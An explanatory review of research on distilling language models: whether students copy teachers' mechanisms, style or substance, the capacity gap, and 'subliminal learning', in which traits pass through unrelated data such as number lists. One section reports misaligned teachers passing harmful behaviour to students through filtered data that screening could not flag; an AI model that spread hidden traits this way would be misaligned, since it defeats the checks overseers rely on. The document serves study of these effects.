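Two systems can behave identically but work differently. For example, one program might multiply single-digit numbers by repeated addition while another looks up the answers in a table. Their outputs would match for every pair of single-digit numbers. Boix-Adserà's method creates such pairs of systems on purpose. The neural network and the explicit decision tree give almost the same answers, but the tree is useful because people can read how it reaches them.

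A student's internal similarity to its teacher can also change without affecting how often their outputs agree. Stanton and colleagues started some students from the same initial random weights as the teacher. These students' activations were slightly more similar to the teacher's than those of other students, with a similarity score of 0.951 instead of 0.939 in the first part of the network. But both groups agreed with the teacher on about 77 per cent of test images.

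Because of this distinction, even a student that matched its teacher's outputs perfectly might not gain all of the teacher's properties. Calibration compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, and both come from its outputs, so a student that matched a calibrated teacher on every input would also be calibrated. It would make the same choices as the teacher, and so have the same dispositions. But honesty and reasoning faithfulness depend on what happens inside the model. A student that matched an honest and faithful teacher on every prompt could still lack both properties, because it could produce the same sentences through a different internal process.

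If a student produces the same outputs as its teacher through a different mechanism, no test based only on prompts and responses could reveal the difference. A researcher would have to examine the student's activations, or change them and observe the effect on its outputs. The difference could also appear if a developer trained both models further, because the same training can affect two mechanisms differently.

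## The view that a weaker student copies style and not substance

A weaker student trained on a stronger model's text can learn to sound like its teacher without matching its abilities. Every training example shows the teacher's tone, length and layout, so the student practices them constantly. But a particular fact may appear once in the data or not at all, and the computation behind an answer is missing unless the teacher writes it out.

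This view is a claim about ability, so evidence for it has to show the student failing at something the teacher can do. Low fidelity to the teacher is not enough, because the student may reach correct answers in a different way. The evidence also has to compare the student with its own performance before distillation, since a student can perform much worse than its teacher and still have learned a good deal.

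### Imitating ChatGPT

The view became prominent in 2023. Developers had trained open models such as Alpaca and Vicuna on text from OpenAI's models, and Vicuna's developers claimed that it reached 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims by training their own imitators. They started from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, Meta's open model. Their main dataset combined about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online with about 37,000 other public examples. They used sampled-text distillation, with up to 150 million tokens of training text.

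About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model had written them. They rated roughly 70 per cent of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues saw the same trends when they used GPT-4 as the judge.

The benchmark results were very different. Gudibande and colleagues tested general knowledge, programming, and factual questions of the kind people type into a search engine. On every benchmark, the imitators did no better, and sometimes worse, than the base model without imitation training. Using a larger base model improved the results, but adding more imitation data did not.

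The crowd workers had responded to style, which the imitators copied well. The last column of the table compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough ceiling on how closely an imitator could match ChatGPT's style.

| Similarity to a ChatGPT answer | LLaMA before imitation | After 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
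| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

In one example, a user asks how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. ChatGPT gives a mostly correct answer with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. The imitator's answer has the same three parts and the same tone, but all of it is wrong. A crowd worker without training in the subject would have little chance of noticing.

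Imitation worked better on a narrow target. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers similar to those in Natural Questions, the factual benchmark. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 on that benchmark before imitation training, 15 after broad imitation and 27 after training on the targeted examples, compared with 31 for ChatGPT.

These scores probably reflect format as well as knowledge. The benchmark requires an exact match with a short answer, and a model that has learned to chat may surround a correct answer with extra words. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training data conflicts with the benchmarks. The fall from 20 to 15 may therefore overstate what the model lost, and the rise to 27 may partly reflect practice at answering briefly. But the lack of improvement on all three benchmarks is good evidence of missing substance,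 because ChatGPT could do these tasks and the imitators came no closer to its performance.

Gudibande and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, from about a thousand times more text than they used for imitation. Fine-tuning mainly teaches the model to use that knowledge. If the training answers go beyond what the student knows, it may even learn to guess. Some of what they call style is still useful to a developer. Their imitation models became less toxic as they learned to decline certain requests, as ChatGPT does.

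### Style that does some of the work

ChatGPT's answers in 2023 mostly presented conclusions. Newer reasoning models first write a long reasoning trace in which they try ideas, check them and backtrack. Their students' training data therefore includes much more of how the teacher reached its answer, so the earlier result may not apply to them.

*Style over Substance* (Lippmann and Yang, 2025) examined 17,000 successful traces from a reasoning model. It identified four kinds of "pivot", a phrase that marks a change of direction: "Wait" for noticing an error, "Let me check" for verification, "What if" for a new approach and "Now I see how" for combining ideas. About 96 per cent of the traces contained at least three of the four kinds.

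They then built two training sets of about 18,000 examples each, covering mathematics, science, logic and code. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote the traces in one set. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no specialised reasoning training, wrote those in the other, prompted to work in stages and use the pivots. Lippmann and Yang kept only traces that ended in a correct answer. For two further comparisons, they changed GPT-4o's traces to lead to wrong answers, and removed the traces from the R1 set, leaving only questions and answers.

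The table shows the percentage of problems that a 32-billion-parameter student solved. MATH500 and AIME 2024 contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond contains 198 hard science questions.

| Training data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the student before distillation) | 76.8 | 16.7 | 49.0 |
| Questions and answers only | 78.8 | 20.0 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4o traces leading to wrong answers | 80.2 | 26.7 | 51.3 |
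| GPT-4o traces with pivots | 83.4 | 46.7 | 53.0 |
| R1 traces | 89.0 | 53.3 | 56.1 |

GPT-4o's traces were nearly as useful as R1's on AIME, although GPT-4o is much weaker at such problems. With the same prompt, GPT-4o solved 5 of the 30 AIME problems, and its student solved 14. The student can hardly have copied this ability from GPT-4o. It must have relied on mathematics it already knew and learned from the traces how to use it more productively.

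The title *Style over Substance* is stronger than the evidence supports. The traces with wrong answers still have correct working until the end, so Lippmann and Yang do not claim that style alone is enough. The student also solved 6 fewer of the 14 AIME problems when only the answers were changed. The main comparisons do not include ordinary GPT-4o solutions without pivots, which would be needed to separate the effect of the pivots from that of correct step-by-step work.

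The style of a reasoning trace could help a student in ways that an authoritative tone in a chatbot's answer does not. Once a model has written "Wait", that word is part of the prefix for everything that follows, and in the training traces it usually precedes a check. A student that learns to write "Wait" at suitable points will therefore check its work more often. Longer traces also give the student more computation before it answers, and Lippmann and Yang found that their students wrote much more after training.

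*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares a distilled model with one trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model. On AIME problems, the distilled model returned to earlier steps more often and frequently wrote words such as "wait" and "maybe", which the other model almost never used. Hu, Lu and colleagues report notable reasoning gains from fewer than 920 examples in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* So few examples cannot teach much mathematics, which again suggests that the student already had most of the knowledge.

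It is less certain whether such gains are robust. Small models that do well after this kind of fine-tuning can fail when the wording or numbers of a problem change. Because of this brittleness, Yang, Huang and colleagues ask in *The Emperor's New Reasoning* how much of the improvement comes from learning the expected format.

### Effort that does not follow difficulty

A student might also learn to write long traces without learning when they are needed. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with data on how long people take to solve problems. The title's first Chinese phrase refers to someone who tries to copy another city's way of walking and forgets their own, and the second to a student who surpasses the teacher.

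Earlier research had found that reasoning models write more on problems that take people longer. Hu and colleagues checked whether this pattern survives distillation. They compared R1 with six students, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, and with six instruction-tuned models from the same families as the students. The problems covered arithmetic, formal logic, comparisons such as who is taller than whom, and everyday judgments about causes. For each model, they correlated the logarithm of its trace length with the logarithm of human solving time.

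| | Average correlation with human solving time | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| Distilled students | 0.34 | 90.0% |
| Instruction-tuned models from the same families | 0.53 | 85.7% |

The students' trace lengths followed the problems' difficulty for humans less closely than did those of their teacher, R1, or the comparison models. Their overall distribution of lengths was close to R1's, but they did not lengthen their traces on the same problems. Hu and colleagues conclude that distillation passes on the appearance of careful thought but not the ability to judge how much thought a problem needs.

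They also describe a "linear inflation law", by which a student multiplies the length of its base model's answers by about 2.44 whatever the problem. The number describes only averages, in tokens per correct answer, compared across six pairs of models. It can't hold for each problem, because multiplying every length by 2.44 adds the same constant, 0.89, to every logarithm. Adding a constant doesn't change a correlation, so the students' correlation with human solving time would have stayed at 0.53.

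The comparison models were not always the students' starting points either. The 7-billion-parameter student began as a pretrained mathematics model, but Hu and colleagues compared it with the instruction-tuned version. So the drop from 0.53 to 0.34 is a difference between two related models, not a change measured in one model before and after training. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, teaches a model to spend effort where it helps. This is plausible, but the comparison did not test it. R1 was much larger than any of the students, and no small model in the comparison had learned to write long traces through reinforcement learning, as R1 had.

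The main reason not to read this as missing substance is that the students were right more often than the comparison models. On syllogisms, average accuracy rose from 83.9 to 96.4 per cent. Everyday causal judgments are a partial exception, because average accuracy rose by only 2.3 points and three of the six students did worse than their comparison models. Overall, the students learned to solve more problems, though less efficiently than their teacher. The only thing of substance they failed to learn was R1's habit of writing more on the problems that people find harder.

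### Where a student's sentences come from

If a student has learned only the surface of its teacher's reasoning, it should fall back on its old habits when it meets new problems. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, looked for this by tracing single sentences. They had distilled models solve test problems, then passed each solution to three models: the teacher, the student as it was before distillation, and the distilled student. For each sentence of $n$ tokens, they calculated the probability that each model gave it in that context, as an average per token:

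$$p(\text{sentence}) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p(w_k)\Big).$$

Averaging keeps long sentences from looking improbable merely because they are long. Each sentence is then sorted into one of four groups based on the three probabilities. The threshold $\beta$ was between 0.1 and 0.2, depending on the models and the test.

| Type of sentence | Rule | Example: teacher, old student, distilled student |
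|---|---|---|
| Shared | All three probabilities are within 0.1 of each other | 0.80, 0.78, 0.82 |
| Teacher | Teacher's is higher than the old student's by more than $\beta$ | 0.60, 0.25, 0.65 |
| Student | Old student's is higher than the teacher's by more than $\beta$ | 0.30, 0.60, 0.62 |
| Boosted | Teacher and old student are close, but the distilled student differs | 0.40, 0.37, 0.70 |

On problems outside the training data, teacher sentences and boosted sentences together made up more than 70 per cent of the text on average, so the students did not simply revert to their original behaviour. Teacher sentences were especially common near the start of a solution, where the model analyses the question and plans. One 7-billion-parameter student also wrote mostly teacher sentences once its solution passed about 4,000 tokens. The original model handled longer texts poorly, so the student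 had no strong earlier behaviour to revert to.

In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, teacher sentences were also more frequent in correct solutions than in wrong ones. Boosted sentences, which the student could already produce but distillation made more likely, were more frequent in wrong solutions. These sentences often contain checks and changes of direction. In a student with 32 billion parameters, they were more frequent in correct solutions, at least in the later stages. Whether stopping to reconsider helps or hinders a student may therefore depend on whether it can find its mistakes.

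A sentence could count as a teacher sentence just because any strong model would assign it a high probability. Liu and colleagues tested for this with a student of R1 by substituting an unrelated model, gpt-oss-120b, for the teacher. Teacher sentences then became the rarest type, so the method detects something specific to R1.

Their last experiment went beyond correlation by selecting the training data. When a training question had several teacher responses, they chose the one with the most teacher sentences. Across four teacher-student pairs, this raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 2.5 points over a random choice. The rule also favours long responses, which contain more sentences of every type, so length may account for part of the gain.

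These results are hard to explain if the student copies only style. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* provides some further evidence from inside the models. It compares the activations of Qwen models with those of their distilled versions. The distilled models had some directions in their activations that the originals lacked, and changing the activations along these directions could make a model think longer or more incisively. This effect on behaviour suggests that distillation changed more than the model's choice of words.

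### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

The usual explanation for the missing substance is the capability gap between teacher and student, which many papers call the capacity gap. Research on image classifiers established the idea before anyone applied it to chatbots. Cho and Hariharan (2019) made the teacher progressively larger and found that the student first improved and then got worse, as Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024) recount in *Revisit the Essence of Distilling Knowledge through Calibration*. Cho and Hariharan proposed stopping the teacher's training early, while Mirzadeh and colleagues (2020) added a model of intermediate size, which learned from the teacher and then taught the student.

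Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured the effect in language models. They used logit distillation with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of text. Their law predicts the student's loss $L_S$ on real text, where lower is better:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{K M}{L_T^{c_0}},$$

$$K = \big(A\,N_S^{-\alpha} + B\,D_S^{-\beta}\big)^{\gamma}, \qquad M = \Big[1 + \big(L_T / (d_1 \tilde L_S)\big)^{1/f_1}\Big]^{-c_1 f_1}.$$

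Here $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens the student trains on. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the same student would reach by training on the same amount of ordinary text without a teacher. $K$ and $M$ are shorthand for the expressions in the second line, and the remaining symbols are positive constants fitted to the experimental results.

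The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The factor $K$ shrinks the penalty as the student gets more parameters or more data, down to zero for an unlimited student, which would match its teacher exactly. The other factors make the penalty grow as the teacher improves. Past some point, improving the teacher raises the penalty by more than it lowers the teacher's loss, so the student's loss rises.

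A simplified example with invented numbers shows the turning point. If $M$ is 1, $c_0$ is 3 and $K$ is 11, then $L_S = L_T + 11/L_T^3$. A teacher with a loss of 3.0 produces a student with a loss of 3.41. Improving the teacher's loss to 2.4 lowers the student's loss to 3.20, but improving it further to 2.0 raises the student's loss to 3.38. For a weaker student, with 22 in place of 11, the best teacher has a loss of about 2.85.

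In the fitted law, $M$ moves this turning point according to the ratio $L_T/\tilde L_S$, which compares how well the teacher and student learn from ordinary text. Teacher size matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss, so a small teacher that trained for a long time can create the same gap as a large one. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had proposed that the student's size determines the best teacher's size. Busbridge and colleagues treat that rule as a special case that holds when every teacher has the most efficient amount of training for its size.

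They also found that the divergence between teacher and student increased steadily as the teacher improved, which supports the idea that a better teacher is harder for the student to model. But a weaker teacher did not always limit the student, and some students ended with a lower loss than their teacher. Given enough data or computing power, ordinary training matched or beat distillation, so having a teacher made training more efficient but did not raise the limit on what the student could learn.

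Fan and colleagues attribute the problem to the teacher. In their experiments with image classifiers, larger teachers were more accurate but less well calibrated, and students did worse as the teacher's calibration got worse. This held across different teachers and when they changed one teacher's calibration by adjusting the temperature of its probabilities. They argue that earlier remedies, such as stopping the teacher's training early or using a teacher of intermediate size, worked because those teachers were better calibrated.

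Changing the temperature also changes how much information the soft labels carry about wrong answers, so the temperature experiments do not isolate calibration. But Fan and colleagues found that large teachers taught better under a loss that compares how teacher and student rank the possible answers and gives less weight to exact probabilities. On this account, some of the capability gap comes from a flawed signal, which a developer can correct without enlarging the student. The account is harder to apply to sampled-text distillation, in which the student never receives the probabilities.

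### Small students of strong reasoners

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known evidence of a capability gap in written reasoning. They trained ten students, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One experiment compared training on long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, with training on short solutions from an ordinary model of the same size. Another compared solutions from ordinary models with 72 and 3 billion parameters. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for students from the Qwen2.5 family.

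| Student size | Long traces | Short solutions | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The smallest students did better with short solutions and the weaker teacher, while the larger ones benefited from long traces and the stronger teacher. A student's knowledge seemed to matter too, since long traces hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics much less than a general model of the same size.

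Li and colleagues also found that the tokens whose likelihood changed most after training were stylistic words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". Such words can start a useful check in a large student but may only lengthen a small student's solution. That would fit the finding by Liu and colleagues that boosted sentences were more common in small models' wrong answers.

Similarly, *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that a stronger model's answers often scored higher on quality than a small model's own answers, but were worse data for training the small model. The paper attributes this to the stronger model's style, which was harder for small models to learn even when the logic was better.

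Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiments of Li and colleagues with Qwen2.5 students and found that distillation usually lowered the student's score. This is a basic objection to this line of work, because it means the table above mostly compares amounts of damage. Long traces harmed the smallest students more than short solutions did, but the table cannot show which teacher would pass on more skill when distillation works. The cause of the damage is unclear. Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest forgetting, a clash of styles, or teacher solutions that were worse than the student's original training data. Runs with fewer weight updates did less harm, so overtraining may have been partly to blame.

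They also objected that Li and colleagues had kept only problems that both teachers in a comparison solved, which removed the correct solutions that only the stronger teacher could supply. They added that some of the students were larger than their teachers, which defeats the usual purpose of distillation.

For a fairer test, Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 tasks that left the student something to learn. The tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, and the teachers outscored the students on these 15 by more than 30 percentage points on average. The researchers used every correct solution from each teacher, and every student was smaller than its teacher. Distilled students now outperformed undistilled ones in most cases. On the tasks where distillation consistently helped, the researchers checked whether the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students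 and lost its advantage as students got larger, as a capability gap would predict.

| Comparison of teachers | Tasks where distillation helped | Tasks with the capability-gap pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion against 72 billion parameters | 11 | 8 |
| Short solutions against long traces | 10 | 2 |

A difference in teacher size still produced the pattern on most tasks, but long traces, the subject of the earlier work's more striking claim, rarely did. When the two teachers differed widely in accuracy, students of the more accurate teacher did at least as well as the other teacher's students at every student size. Most of that advantage came from having more correct solutions to train on. On two tasks, the stronger teacher supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many, and its lead largely disappeared when Kajitsuka and colleagues gave both students the same number.

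The individual counts are uncertain because most results come from a single training run and each task had only about 100 test questions. But small students of a strong teacher did better than undistilled students on most of the tasks where there was much to learn, so the earlier evidence does not show that they learn nothing of substance. The capability gap is still real in some settings, and it affects which teacher works best.

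### Methods pass more easily than facts

The hard tests in Lippmann and Yang's experiments allow a more direct check, because each student can be compared with the same model before distillation. The next table shows the share of the original score gap to R1 that each student trained on R1's traces closed. For example, if R1 scored 90, a student that improved from 50 to 70 closed half the gap.

| Student | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
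|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 53% | 24% | 11% |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 58% | 35% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 61% | 61% | 31% |

All three students improved on all three tests, which the models trained to imitate ChatGPT had not done on theirs. One student went from solving 5 of 30 AIME problems to solving 16, which it would not have done by copying only the style of R1's reasoning. Some of the training questions came from public collections of competition mathematics, which may overlap with the tests, but memorised answers would explain little of this gain because the same student solved only 6 problems after training on the questions and answers alone.

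The gains were smallest on GPQA, which depends more on specialised knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology. The smallest student closed about a ninth of the gap on GPQA, compared with half on MATH500. A trace can show a student methods it can reuse on other problems, such as setting up an equation and checking the result, but a fact about one chemical reaction helps only with questions about that reaction. A set of 18,000 examples cannot contain many of the facts that a new test will require.

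The GPQA figures are rough, since five percentage points on that test is ten questions. The training data also contained more mathematics than science, which may explain some of the contrast. Still, the pattern agrees with what Gudibande and colleagues found for factual questions. Distillation improved how these students used what they knew, but supplied much less of the knowledge they lacked.

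## The view that outputs carry more than they show

The third view is that a student can also acquire traits that no reader would find in the teacher's text, unlike the style and substance that the earlier experiments tested for. The main evidence for this view is subliminal learning.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026. They give one copy of a model, the teacher, a trait, either by fine-tuning or with a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation). The teacher writes data on an unrelated subject, such as continuations of number lists, and a filter removes any response that refers to the trait. The researchers then fine-tune another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining data and ask it about the trait.

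In the best-known experiment, a system prompt made the teacher prefer owls, and the student was trained on lists of numbers the teacher wrote, such as "285, 574, 384". The student came to prefer owls too. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) gives the rates for GPT-4.1 with various animals and trees. Students named their teacher's favourite more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for students of a teacher with no favourite. The control students had also trained on a teacher's output, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the difference.

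Cloud and colleagues also tested a more serious trait, misalignment. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers on other subjects. Cloud's team used such a model as a teacher and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the lists it generated, but a student trained on those lists still produced harmful outputs. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the team kept only correct answers with harmless reasoning. The student again became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

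Cloud and colleagues checked whether a filter had missed hidden references to the trait. They asked language models to look for them, put the data in a model's prompt instead of training the model on it, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

Changing the student gave better evidence. A copy of GPT-4.1 nano learned a preference for an animal from numbers generated by a teacher based on the same model, but Qwen2.5 did not. If the numbers had referred to the animal in a way that other models could interpret, Qwen2.5 should have been able to learn the preference too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same saved weights.

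The effect also occurs in small image classifiers. In the experiment on missing threes by Hinton and colleagues, the student saw other digits and the teacher's probabilities for them. Cloud and colleagues removed both. They gave the network a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning and trained the teacher to classify digits with its ten ordinary outputs. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and was trained on images of random noise to match only the extra outputs. It could then classify handwritten digits.

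Li, Ying and colleagues repeated this experiment with controls in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026). The student classified 75 per cent of digits correctly when it shared the teacher's initial weights and 9.5 per cent, about chance, when it did not. Training only the layers that feed both sets of outputs gave 73 per cent accuracy, while training only the weights of the extra outputs gave 8 per cent. The student had to change the shared layers to match the extra outputs, and those changes also helped it recognise digits.

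### Why one small step moves a student toward its teacher

Cloud and colleagues prove that when a student and its teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, or at worst in a neutral direction. This holds whatever inputs the student trains on.

To see why, let $\theta_0$ be the shared weights. The teacher takes a small training step $\Delta = -\eta_T \nabla L_T(\theta_0)$ to lower its loss $L_T$ on some task. The student then tries to match the teacher's outputs on an input $x$ by lowering half the squared difference between them. If $J$ contains the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights, the teacher's step has changed its outputs by about $J\Delta$. The student's step is therefore

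$$\delta \approx \eta\, J^{\top}J\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the two steps never point in opposing directions. The student's step also changes the teacher's original loss by about $-(\eta/\eta_T)\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2$, so unless $J\Delta$ is zero, the student gets slightly better at a task it was not trained on. This holds whether the input is a photograph, random noise or a list of numbers, because the input affects only $J$.

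If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, the difference between the two models' outputs is no longer $J\Delta$. Most of it comes from how the models differed before the teacher learned anything, and the inner product of the two steps can be negative as easily as positive.

The theorem does not determine how large the effect will be. Suppose a model has two weights and the teacher's training raised each by 1, but the outputs on the student's training data depend only on the first. The student can learn to raise the first weight, which brings it closer to the teacher, but it learns nothing about the second. A trait that depends on the second weight will not pass to the student, however long it trains. Phuong and Lampert's linear student had the same limitation.

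Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, measured how much of a change shows up in unrelated outputs. They trained networks to classify both digits and clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the teacher's weights before that last step and was trained only to match the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. In two small convolutional networks, the student picked up almost none of the confusion. In a narrow fully connected network, it made the swap 41 per cent as often as the teacher, and wider networks passed on less. Shared starting weights are therefore not enough to pass on a trait that barely affects the outputs the student sees.

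The choice of inputs matters for the same reason. Li and colleagues found that the digit classifier learned more from noise images than from real digits, and they suggest that random inputs exercise more of the network. They saw a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-7B. Its students named cats as their favourite animal in 91 per cent of answers after training on number lists from a teacher that favoured cats, but in 34 per cent after training on that teacher's answers to medical questions. Before this training, the model named cats in 3 per cent of answers.

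The theorem also covers only one training step. Real training takes thousands, and after the first, the student no longer has the shared weights. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the digit experiment through whole training runs. On 78 per cent of steps, the update that matched the extra outputs also improved digit classification. The two gradients were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But the effect of this slight alignment accumulated over many steps, and the students reached an average accuracy of 55 per cent across 100 runs.

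Kitkana and Arora then removed the helpful part of each update whenever the two gradients agreed. Accuracy fell to chance level, 10 per cent, although the students matched the extra outputs as well as before. So in this small network, the alignment that the theorem describes for one step causes the transfer over many steps.

### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

The theorem does not identify which parts of a number list matter to a language model. Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed an answer called token entanglement. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe it as a two-way link in which making "owl" more likely also makes an unrelated number such as "087" more likely, and vice versa.

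Such links arise because a language model has far more tokens than dimensions in its final layer. The model computes each token's logit as the dot product of its final activations and the token's vector, and there are too many of these vectors for all of them to be at right angles to one another. Suppose the vector for "owl" is (1, 0) and the vector for "087" is (0.3, 0.95). If a system prompt moves the activations by 1 in the direction of "owl", the logit of "087" rises by 0.3, which multiplies its odds against an unaffected token by 1.35. A student that learns to write "087" more often may also become more likely to say "owl".

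Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that transfer persisted when they left entangled tokens out of the training data. They traced the signal to divergence tokens, which are positions in a text where two teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. For example, an owl-loving and a cat-loving teacher might both continue a list with 384, but then one would write 902 and the other 617, so only the second number is a divergence token. When they trained students on these positions alone, the students still acquired the preference. When they excluded these positions from the loss, the preference weakened or disappeared.

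*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives a reason why so few positions matter. It compares the probability of each token under prompts that induce a trait with its probability under neutral prompts. In lists from an owl-loving teacher, the five tokens with the largest differences accounted for 67 per cent of the total difference in an average sequence. For a teacher prompted to give malicious responses, the figure was 71 per cent.

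The signal in number lists is also fragile. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys it. The paper compares the teacher to a random network that turns a preference into an arbitrary change in its outputs. A student can recover the preference from this change only if it shares that network.

Both accounts locate the signal, but neither explains how a few numbers change a student's answers to questions about animals. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, point out that a student that has acquired a preference for cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal. If training had only made the word "cat" more likely, the student would sometimes give that answer.

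### Steering-vector distillation

Blank and colleagues explain subliminal learning through steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour toward a trait. They argue that a system prompt such as "You love cats" has nearly the same effect as adding one steering vector, and that the student learns to add a similar vector itself.

They define both vectors as average differences in activations. Let $h_0$ be the activations of the original model, $h_S$ those of the fine-tuned student, and $x$ a request to continue a number list. Then

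$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h_0(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big],$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_S(\text{neutral prompt}, x) - h_0(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big].$$

The teacher's vector measures how the trait prompt changes the original model's activations, and the student's vector measures how fine-tuning changed the student's activations. As training proceeded, the student's vector came to point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. For students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

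Similar directions do not prove that the vectors cause the transfer, so Blank and colleagues added and removed them.

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the teacher's vector sufficient? | Generate the numbers with the vector added and no trait prompt | Students acquired the trait |
| Is it necessary? | Keep the trait prompt but remove the vector while the teacher writes | Nearly all of the transfer disappeared |
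| Is the student's vector sufficient? | Add the vector to the original model without fine-tuning | The model expressed the trait far more often |
| Is it necessary? | Reset the student's activations along the vector to the original model's values | More than half of the transferred behaviour disappeared |

These tests used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B with prompted teachers. A Qwen teacher fine-tuned to prefer cats had a weaker effect, with its students naming cats only 19 per cent of the time. Adding the student's vector to the original model produced 58 per cent of that preference, and removing it from the student eliminated more than 80 per cent. One direction therefore accounts for most of the effect.

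The account also explains why numbers alone can pass on a trait. Adding a vector to a model's activations changes the probabilities of all its later tokens, including numbers unrelated to cats, so a student can predict the teacher's numbers better if it makes the same change. When Blank and colleagues added the cat vector to the original Qwen model at a single position, the model's loss on the teacher's numbers fell from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, about a third of the improvement from giving it the actual cat prompt. Once learned, the change also affects what the student says about animals.

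If this is right, a trait should pass to the student only when a steering vector can produce it. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals in Qwen. They measured how often the original model named each animal under steering, and how often a student named it after training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for that animal. The two rates correlated at 0.75. Steering never made the model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences transferred. Peacocks were an exception, since steering worked well but the preference did not transfer after two passes through the data, though it did after ten.

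They also had the teacher generate numbers with random vectors added to its activations. Students learned these vectors too, but acquired no recognisable trait. So the student recovers a direction in its own activations, and that direction becomes a preference or a personality only if the model already represents it that way.

The explanation does not extend to the digit classifier. Adding a constant vector to a layer's activations is the same as changing its bias terms, but a student that could change only these terms stayed close to chance.

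### Low-rank training and the choice of optimiser

Most experiments on open language models use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and the inner dimension they share is called the rank. For a matrix with 3,584 rows and columns, a correction of rank 8 has about 57,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 12.8 million in the full matrix.

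Blank and colleagues found that preferences passed from teacher to student when they fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with LoRA, but not when they fine-tuned all the weights. Nief and colleagues found that the LoRA rank also matters. In Qwen2.5-7B, students of a teacher that loved wolves named wolves 1 per cent of the time at rank 2, 50 per cent at rank 32 and 10 per cent at rank 512, close to the original model's 9 per cent. They suggest that a student with too much freedom can learn the distribution of the teacher's numbers without the preference.

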